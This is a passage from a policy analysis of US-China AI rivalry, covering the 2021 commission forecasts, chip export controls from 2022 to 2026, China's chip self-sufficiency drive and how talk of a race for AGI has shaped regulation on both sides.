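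Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, disputed the forecast itself. He told Northrop that there was an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities and that the United States had an enduring lead. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), an index that combines measures such as investment, research and patents, offers some support for his view. On this index, the United States overtook China in 2018, three years before the final report, and led by 70 points to 40 in 2023. Private investment in AI that year was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. But China granted nearly three times as many AI patents, so the result depends partly on how the index weights each measure.

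The United States still led China in AI in 2026. Brookings describes a clear American advantage across a wide range of tests. It expects the four largest American cloud companies to spend $650 billion that year, whereas Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Feith, who supports export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. But Chinese models were only months behind.

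The commission's forecast covers the decade to 2031, so it could still come true. The commissioners predicted a Chinese lead only if trends continued, so a failed forecast would not show that they were wrong in 2021. Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories partly to a lack of capital and partly to American export controls, some of which the commission had recommended. The controls may therefore have helped prevent the lead that the commission forecast. Ding's view offers a simpler explanation, that the United States had an enduring lead and would have kept it without the controls. His prediction that AI would not have a huge effect on the economy or national security within a decade has fared less well, and companies planning to spend $650 billion on AI in a single year evidently expect a larger effect.

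### Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for American leaders, also completed a study, *Global Trends 2040*, in March 2021. It describes five possible worlds instead of making one prediction. In the first, the United States leads a revival of democracies, helped by rapid technological progress, while strict controls hold back innovation in China and Russia. In another, China is the leading state but does not dominate a disordered world. In a third, the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technology. In the last two, the world splits into separate blocs, or a global movement for reform follows a food crisis.

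A reader could use the study to support American investment in AI, trade with China or preparations for a divided world economy. The council made no policy recommendations and said the study did not represent official policy. It would be hard to trace a law to the study, whereas the commission's report came with draft legislation.

The contrast between the commission's forecast and the intelligence council's scenarios fits the idea that a single alarming forecast prompts governments to act more than a set of scenarios does. But it is not a fair test, because the commission had a mandate to propose action, a wealthy chairman who campaigned for its ideas and an audience in Congress that had asked for its advice. The council's analysts had none of these, and their study covered climate, population and migration as well as technology. If the commission had published five scenarios with the same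 draft laws, Congress might still have passed many of those laws. The council also assumed that rivalry between China and the United States would shape most of its scenarios, so presenting alternatives did not remove the idea of a contest.

### What reached China

Little direct evidence shows how Chinese officials received the commission's report. They could easily have read it, since the commission published the full text and its implementation plans. Zeng's review shows that Chinese military writers studied American documents closely and sometimes read hostile intentions into civilian ones. The commission's report required less interpretation, because its second half was titled "Winning the Technology Competition" and named China as the competitor to beat.

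It is even less clear that China did more because of the report. The Chinese government had set its targets for 2030 four years earlier, and its companies already had commercial reasons to build better models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that China is not racing now but may feel compelled to start if the race story spreads. It does not find that the commission's forecast has already had this effect.

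If the commission affected Chinese behaviour, it most likely did so through the chip controls of October 2022, which could have had an effect even if nobody in Beijing had read the forecast. The commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, and one of its members helped prepare the policy. The commission's share of the responsibility is uncertain, because other officials and researchers wanted similar controls and might have obtained them without its help.

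## Chip export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and it intended to refuse most applications. The controls also covered the machines that make such chips. China had been trying to make its own chips since well before 2022, so it is hard to tell how much the controls added to its effort.

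### The forecast about compute

Companies train large AI models on tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. If more compute produces better AI, a government that can cut off the supply of chips can help decide which country leads.

Three weeks before the controls took effect, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to succeed the commission. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he predicted that a few technologies, including chips and AI, would matter far more than the rest over the coming decade. He described a competitor "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States.

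Sullivan said American officials had until then thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This went further than the commission, which had recommended a lead of at least two generations. The old policy let China improve its chips without provoking new controls as long as American chips improved too. Because the new policy treats any Chinese advance as an American loss, it leaves no level of Chinese technology at which both sides can feel safe. Sullivan also praised the controls that had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in its military equipment. Chinese officials who read his remarks had little reason to see the coming measures as defensive.

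The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule, added the military part of the forecast. It said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It cited China's intention, stated in the 2017 plan, to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also quoted an American intelligence assessment from April 2021, which predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

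The second question of the causal test, whether the forecast shaped a decision, therefore has a clearer answer here than for the American reports of 2016. Officials drafting a regulation do look for documents to support it, but Sullivan had already given much the same reasons in public. The bureau also cited an "urgent need" to counter China and put the controls on chipmaking machines into force before the public could comment. In the terms of securitization theory, officials used a threat to justify an exceptional measure.

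In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, traces the idea of controlling AI through chips to AI safety researchers who originally wanted to stop anyone from misusing powerful systems. By his account, some of them began to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, then helped design the Biden administration's controls.

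Chinese policy also gave American officials grounds for concern. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that states become more fearful when they cannot tell a rival's civilian technology from its military technology. Since the 1990s the United States had generally allowed civilian sales to China and blocked those that would directly strengthen its armed forces. President Xi Jinping's policy of "military-civil fusion", which brings companies and the armed forces closer together, made the two kinds of sale harder to tell apart. American officials responded by restricting sales to the whole country.

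The bureau gave this reason in the 2022 rule, so Kot's explanation fits the record, though one case cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere. It also explains why the two governments described the same measure differently. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said the United States was not seeking to separate its economy from China's. But a chip industry expert told The New York Times that five years earlier he would have considered such rules an act of war.

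### How the controls work

Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needs a licence to send China a chip that exceeds set performance limits, or a computer that contains one, and the bureau refuses applications by default. Factories in Taiwan make the most advanced chips, so a ban on American exports alone would have achieved little. The bureau extended the licence requirement to certain chips that foreign companies make with American technology or software.

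The rule also restricts the sale of chipmaking machines and requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping China produce advanced chips, even if they cannot tell what the chips are for. The bureau reviews applications case by case for factories in China that belong to American or allied companies. It also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies to which exporters may not sell American technology without a licence.

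| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First country-wide controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | New performance limits for chips; more technologies covered |
| December 2024 | More chipmaking tools covered; many more Chinese companies on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system for AI chips, dropped in May before enforcement |
| April 2025 | Stop on sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
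| December 2025 | Permission for sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies |

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the two main extensions of the controls to 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the earlier limits. Triolo explains that the H20 was useful for inference (running a model after training), which American officials saw as the last point where they could hold China back. The Trump administration relented on the H20 within months. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the next chip the administration approved as Nvidia's second most powerful for AI. Chinese buyers learned from these reversals that Washington could withdraw a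 permission as quickly as it had granted one, so they had reason to look for suppliers at home even when the market was open.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with compute above a threshold. The threshold equals the compute of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on.

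Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from evading the existing controls by renting chips abroad. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Officials did not need a new forecast about China to justify the rule, because the earlier controls had created the loophole.

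### China's funds, purchases and countermeasures

China's government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. A year later it issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace foreign technology in many sectors, including chips. The contest over chips therefore existed before October 2022, which answers the first question of the causal test.

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that the Chinese state will have put well over $150 billion into chips between 2014 and 2030. The association's members want subsidies of their own. The estimated spending averages about $9 billion a year, far less than the "nearly limitless resources" that Sullivan described. The American CHIPS Act provided nearly six times that annual average, although the article likens China's spending to passing such a law almost every year.

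Total spending for the whole period cannot show how much China added because of the controls. The national fund's third phase, which began in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. But those phases had started in 2014 and 2019, so a new one was due in 2024 anyway. The controls may have influenced its size more than its date, and may also have influenced what the money bought. According to The Cipher Brief, total investment in Chinese chips dipped slightly in early 2025, while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent. One would expect China to respond in this area, because American controls had made foreign equipment much harder to buy.

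The Chinese government also presses companies to buy domestic chips. CSIS attributes the shift away from foreign suppliers to official pressure, fear of new controls, and better Chinese products. The trend is strongest in older kinds of chip, where Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. It began eight years before the American limits on AI chips, so those limits cannot have started it. Forecasters expected domestic companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huawei and other local companies were overtaking Nvidia there by June, after Washington had allowed sales of the H200.

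Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei had its own reason to develop them, because the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ren, Huawei's founder, asked The New York Times to pass on his thanks to President Trump and predicted that China would overtake the United States in chips. Huawei gains from Nvidia's absence and from any belief that the controls are futile, so Ren's thanks are weak evidence that the controls backfired.

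China's limits on critical mineral exports are more clearly a response to the American chip controls. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after the second extension of those controls. Triolo lists bans on minerals and rare earths as retaliation for the controls. This is only partly right about rare earths, since China restricted several of them in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs.

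On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. The measure resembles the American controls, but, as with the 2017 plan, that alone does not show that China acted out of fear or retaliation.

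| Chinese measure | Date | Relation to the American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 2014 | Older policy; largest phase came after the controls |
| Made in China 2025 | 2015 | Older policy |
| Pressure to buy domestic chips | Before 2022 | Older policy; buyers also fear new controls |
| Growth of Huawei's Ascend line | 2025–2026 | Partly a response; Huawei faced earlier restrictions |
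| Ban on three minerals | December 2024 | Retaliation |
| Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Similar method; prevention of misuse is one stated aim |

China might have sought independence in chips even with free access to American ones. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking machines with the similar but simpler machines that make solar cells. China came to dominate solar equipment even though the United States never restricted it. CSIS attributes China's slower progress in chipmaking machines mainly to their far greater complexity. The comparison seriously weakens the claim that the controls caused the whole Chinese effort, but it does not show how fast that effort would have grown without them.

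### Companies that lost their American suppliers

Economists can get closer to answering the fourth question, whether the rival did more than it would have done anyway, by comparing Chinese companies that faced restrictions with similar ones that did not. The most detailed such study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examined an earlier American rule, from 2007, that restricted goods with both civilian and military uses.

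American officials first listed 77 categories of goods, then removed 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories before 2007 with companies that had imported only goods in the removed ones. The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent in value, and its imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. These companies then increased their research and filed more patents than the comparison group, and the difference grew over time.

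The Chinese companies that already made the restricted goods responded even more strongly, more than quadrupling their patent applications in the restricted technologies. The increase probably started from a small base, since the share of suppliers that applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Still, they concentrated their new work on the restricted goods.

American officials chose the 18 removed categories based on how useful each product was to an army, how much of it American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Importers of these goods may therefore have differed from other companies in ways that affected their research. Liu and colleagues obtained similar results with other methods of matching companies, which reduces this worry. It is less clear whether the results apply to the controls of 2022. A company can replace many industrial parts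 with some extra research, but nobody in China had a substitute for the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips.

The extra research came mostly from companies the state did not own, which suggests that they were replacing lost supplies rather than following orders from Beijing. This is the change in incentives that Biggs describes. But a company that designs a part because it can no longer buy one is not necessarily racing. By itself, the study shows that export controls can make a rival more inventive, but it does not show that they make the rival's government afraid of falling behind.

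Companies on the Entity List suffered badly. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare them with companies not on the list. Those on the list shrank but, judging by measures such as solvency, mostly did not become more likely to fail. The true losses may be smaller, because the researchers could not tell how many companies had moved business into new ones with different names. The researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and regard the list as a valuable tool.

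| Comparison | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|
| Chinese importers of restricted goods, 2007 rule | Research spending up 49%; patent applications up 41%; active inventors up 30% |
| Chinese suppliers of restricted goods, 2007 rule | Patent applications in restricted technologies up 361% |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List | Revenue down 58%; employment down 33%; assets down 36% |
| American patent applicants in China, restricted fields | Applications down 12–40% |

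Several studies that Albertson and colleagues review found that listed companies spent more on research or filed more patents. Other economists have found that listing reduced the number and quality of patents. The findings may differ because a company that loses over half its revenue has a stronger reason to innovate but less money to do it with. Suppliers and competitors also have a stronger reason to innovate but don't lose that revenue, and the evidence that they increased their efforts is more consistent.

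Cautious American companies also went further than the restrictions required, which gave more Chinese companies a reason to find alternatives. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under restrictions. According to Albertson and colleagues' summary of the paper, these suppliers stopped selling to any Chinese customers, including unrestricted ones, and lost profits and jobs. Their former customers found new suppliers in China and elsewhere. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found the fall in American patent applications shown in the table but no significant fall in Chinese applications at home.

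### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls took effect, so it is difficult to tell which of the two caused the Chinese spending that followed. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes the chatbot's success as a shock to Beijing, where officials feared that China would fall behind and that the chatbot might undermine official ideology and the stability of the regime. They regulated chatbots at home while promoting Chinese ones. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed Americans.

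Zeng calls this a security dilemma, and it would have arisen without any official forecast, because a different commercial product frightened each government. ChatGPT could also have caused both the new American forecasts and the new Chinese spending after 2022, though it cannot have caused the controls imposed before its release.

China's spending helps separate the two causes. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a reason to build models and buy the best chips available from any country, while the controls gave them a reason to make chips and chipmaking machines at home. The jump in equipment spending in early 2025 therefore points to the controls, whereas the rush to build chatbots in 2023 is easier to attribute to ChatGPT.

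DeepSeek released its V3 model in late 2024 and R1 in early 2025, and critics of the export controls took the models as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 extension of the controls stopped those sales. The models therefore show that good engineers could do a great deal with chips the first version of the controls allowed, but they are weaker evidence of how China would manage under the later, stricter limits. Triolo quotes Jack Clark of the American AI company Anthropic, who argued that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but Clark's point is reasonable, since a company that succeeds with few chips would probably do better with more.

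DeepSeek's success also helped produce new controls. The United States stopped exports of the H20 to China about three months after DeepSeek released R1, when American officials had begun to worry about the chips that run such models. In this episode, at least, each side's progress or restrictions gave the other a reason to act.

### More effort and less compute

Triolo believes talk of an arms race has become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". In his account, American officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they restricted Chinese companies that were mostly building civilian products. Those companies and the Chinese government responded by building an independent chip industry. He adds that even Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls sped up China's technological progress. The controls also made it harder for the two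 countries to cooperate on AI safety, because some leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists.

Triolo's evidence is strong on chips but weaker on AGI. He writes that officials in Beijing know about the idea of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. If so, the controls had by mid-2025 produced a drive for independence in chips, which is not the same as a race to AGI. Scholars still dispute whether the Chinese government seeks AGI. Even so, Triolo may be right about the risk, since a country that has built its own chip industry out of necessity will be better able to enter such a race later.

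Defenders of the controls point out that China has much less compute than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and estimated how many of Huawei's Ascend chips that would run. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of about 3 to 12 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began to clear the land in October 2023, and the site has cost $6.4 billion so far.

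National production shows a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each is much weaker. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

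Some defenders of the controls overstate their case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's output for 2026. The council makes a stronger argument about imports, estimating that three million H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If this is roughly right, the controls have set China back several years in computing capacity.

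The original forecast assumed that compute decides which country leads, but this is less certain. Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026, a much smaller gap than one would expect from the difference in chip production. Chinese companies had older American chips and could rent newer ones abroad, though the November 2026 rule is meant to prevent such rentals. The next few years should show how much this access mattered.

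The controls can increase China's effort and reduce its capacity at the same time. Suppose a country imports 90 units of compute a year and makes 10, and its own production grows by 20 per cent a year. A rival then cuts the imports to 10, and the country works harder, raising its production growth to 40 per cent a year.

| Year | Compute with free imports | Compute under controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
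| 4 | 111 | 48 |
| 7 | 126 | 115 |
| 8 | 133 | 158 |

For seven years the country has less compute than it would have had without the controls, although it is trying harder throughout, and in the eighth year it has more. A critic of the controls who measures research and a defender who measures compute could both be right for most of that time. But the example assumes that imports would have stayed at 90. If foreign chips improve so quickly that imports would also have grown by 40 per cent a year, the controls leave the country behind permanently. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, which puts China closer to this second case for now.

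American officials had predicted that China would spend heavily to catch up, and that it would overtake the United States unless they acted. The controls probably increased China's spending by giving its companies and officials new reasons to pay for domestic chips, but so far they seem to have made China less likely to overtake the United States. If AI brings a decisive advantage within a few years, as some American officials expect, the computing power China has lost matters more than its extra effort to make its own chips. If the contest lasts for decades, a Chinese chip industry that no longer depends on American technology could matter more, and Washington would have lost one of its few means of slowing China down.

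## The American call to race for AGI and China's response, 2024 to 2026

American officials meant their chip controls to slow China down. On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed that the United States also speed up its own AI development through a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. American companies were competing with one another to build AGI, but two years after the proposal there was little public evidence that the Chinese government was competing to build it too.

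### The commission's evidence

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 as a standing body to report on the security effects of trade with China. According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all 12 members voted for the report. They singled out ten of its 32 recommendations as especially important, with the AGI programme first. They did not specify a sum or a deadline for the programme, but they wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill urgent defence orders before others.

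The recommendation's definition of AGI combined two different goals. It described systems "as good as or better than" people at every kind of thinking, and said they would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first goal by matching capable people at everything, without surpassing the best of them at anything. The second goal is closer to superintelligence, so a reader in Beijing could have taken the recommendation as a plan for either a very useful tool or lasting American supremacy.

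The evidence on Chinese AI in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is mainly about chips, cloud computing, data and military uses. China was trying hard in most of these areas but was still behind. The United States led in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 per cent of the world cloud market, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei had about 8 per cent. Chinese government departments planned to raise the country's computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, which is a large increase but hardly a crash programme in such a fast-growing industry.

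None of this evidence shows that Chinese leaders had decided to build AGI. The commissioners had a historical argument, since China had run secret or centrally directed technology projects before, including Project 596, which produced its atomic bomb in 1964. But this history shows only what a Chinese government could do after making such a decision. McNamara reasoned similarly in 1961, when he planned for the missiles the Soviet Union could build, although he had no evidence that it meant to build them.

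One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further and told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He had advised the head of Palantir, one of the companies that had pressed for more military spending on AI, and later became an Under Secretary of State. His appointment gave the idea an advocate inside the government, though it doesn't show that he persuaded anyone.

Days later, on 28 November, the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2024) reported the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like" initiative to compete with China, alongside its proposals on trade. The article quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive. It was in English and partly for foreign readers, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought in private, but it does show that they could easily have read the recommendation.

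### What followed in Washington

Congress does not appear to have created the AGI programme. Some critics disputed only its design. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but preferred to model the effort on the Apollo moon programme, which drew on the whole of society.

The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed its goal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). But some officials behind the policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the president's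 chief adviser on AI, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology.

The plan's proposals fit this commercial goal. They included fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Much of this would help American companies sell more AI even if China gave up AI research. A Chinese official who read only the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, would have had little reason to guess that the people who wrote it disagreed about AGI.

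The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. He told the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The order was meant to speed up scientific discovery and did not make AGI a target. Trump could not provide new money by executive order, so the mission depended on what Congress approved. The commission may have helped popularize the comparison, but the Department of Energy grew out of the original Manhattan Project and could have made the comparison without it.

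Trump's own language did not soften. In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to.

| Date | American statement | Main goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | USCC recommendation | Reach AGI first | No programme of the kind proposed |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Global dominance, largely through sales of American technology | Fewer federal rules; faster approval of data centres |
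| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Faster scientific research | A Department of Energy programme dependent on Congress for money |
| September 2026 | President Trump's statements | Stay ahead of China | A voluntary safety accord later that month |

Official race talk therefore had more effect on rules than on public spending. Private companies paid for most of the computing power, and they were competing with domestic rivals for customers. In an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and use the possibility of Chinese AGI as a justification. Even the US government did not consistently act as if it were racing China to AGI. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which would make little sense if officials expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the other.

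The commission's researchers have since described a second contest, over industrial data. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argued that Chinese manufacturers were collecting this data as they used open models, which anyone can download. It argued that the data could give China an advantage even if American controls kept the country short of compute for training. The paper repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, but a Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to counter an advantage that came from factories.

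### What Chinese planners wrote

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is the best-known argument that China is not racing for superintelligence. The fiction in the title is the claim that China is racing. He still considers it plausible that AI could one day speed up AI research so much that the leading country could keep its lead indefinitely, in passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). If he is right on both points, a false story about a race is especially dangerous, because the lead in a real race would be worth fighting over.

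Chinese policy documents mostly support him. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ Initiative in 2024 as a way to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's detailed plan of August 2025 called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These dated targets make the plan an official forecast of adoption, but Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The planners' most urgent concerns were economic growth and an ageing population.

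In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The word "explore" commits it to very little, and the Chinese term for AGI also means something closer to "general-purpose AI". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A country that adopts electricity late loses income but can catch up, so a government that sees AI this way has less reason to fear a rival's early lead.

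Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough. Some prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world, and that bigger language models alone would not achieve this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes the preference for adoption to China's strong industry and plentiful specialised data, combined with fewer advanced chips and less capital. She suggests that the American chip controls may have made a race to AGI less attractive to Chinese companies and a domestic chip industry more attractive.

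Investment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than the usual comparisons suggest. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba plans to spend far more. Dollar figures also exaggerate the difference in effort, because Chinese engineers cost less. USCC reported that American multinationals in high-tech industries spent 240 per cent more on research than Chinese firms in 2021, but only 80 per cent more after adjusting for wages. The adjustment matters less for AI than for most research, because so much AI spending goes on chips.

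Transformer makes a stronger argument from compute. A state programme to build AGI by the American method would require China to bring its computing power together, and Chinese officials had made no concerted move to do so. The Army's intelligence chief reasoned similarly in 1960, when he argued that the failure to find Soviet missile sites was itself evidence.

### Hidden or changing intentions

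Defenders of the race forecast reply that published plans are a poor guide to what the Chinese leadership wants. Abiri (2025), a critic of race talk, concedes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the government's deliberations are opaque and that scholars must infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. A government that had secretly decided to race would probably still publish plans about factories and pensions.

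Some public statements from China do sound competitive. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that China should occupy "the high ground" in the most important AI technologies. At a meeting in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology, told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, wrote in the party's newspaper that year that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. These statements show that Chinese leaders want to compete and fear dependence on foreign technology. They are weaker evidence of a race for AGI, because Xi could have said the same about AI for factories.

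Chinese companies provide more direct evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Bank of China plan to provide 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry. The Chinese government would not need its own Manhattan Project if it could let companies do the research and take control later. But the same is true of the US government, and executives in both countries have reason to promise investors AGI whatever their governments intend.

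The best argument for alarm is that Chinese policy may be changing. The AI+ plan of 2025 left out AGI, while the Five-Year Plan of 2026 included it, though only as something to explore. China's commerce ministry also issued draft export controls on AI in October 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, came out the same month and cites the absence of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race as a sign that the United States and China were not yet racing. The draft controls fall well short of nuclear secrecy, but they weaken that part of the paper's argument.

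Some stages of a secret programme would also be easier to hide than others. Satellite photographs show large data centres, like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, but would not reveal a small team working on better algorithms. The lack of a visible Chinese build-up is therefore good evidence against a race based on large-scale computing, but poor evidence about research that needs less compute.

Rendall and his co-authors see no clear public sign that China wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they fear that American talk of a race could push it into trying. A Chinese leader who does not believe superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage may still have to consider that American leaders do, and that they might use a lead to disarm China.

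Nobody has yet documented such a reaction in Beijing. The new line in the Five-Year Plan followed the commission's recommendation, the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, but it also followed DeepSeek's success and rapid progress in American models. Those developments could have interested Chinese planners in general AI without any forecast. Drafts of the plan might show which mattered more, but the government has not released them. If American statements did produce the line, China's response so far is a promise to explore general AI.

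### Race talk and safety rules

Race talk can also discourage governments from regulating AI. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. He disputes the three assumptions behind it: that a faster country will keep its lead, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the lead will make the country safer than the rules would have. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. If leads disappear so quickly, a country that drops a rule to gain a few months may permanently lose the rule's protection in exchange for a brief advantage.

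Racing can also bring the rival closer, according to an article in Lawfare. Competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so a company that moves faster gives them more to learn from. A forecast that China is catching up could therefore come partly true even if Chinese officials never heard of the forecast.

American politicians have cited the race with China as a reason to oppose regulation. When Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI and called its safeguards onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats cited the race too, but some argued that sensible rules would help the United States lead. Trump and Cruz also favoured lighter regulation for other reasons, so they might well have opposed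 the rules even if China had no AI industry.

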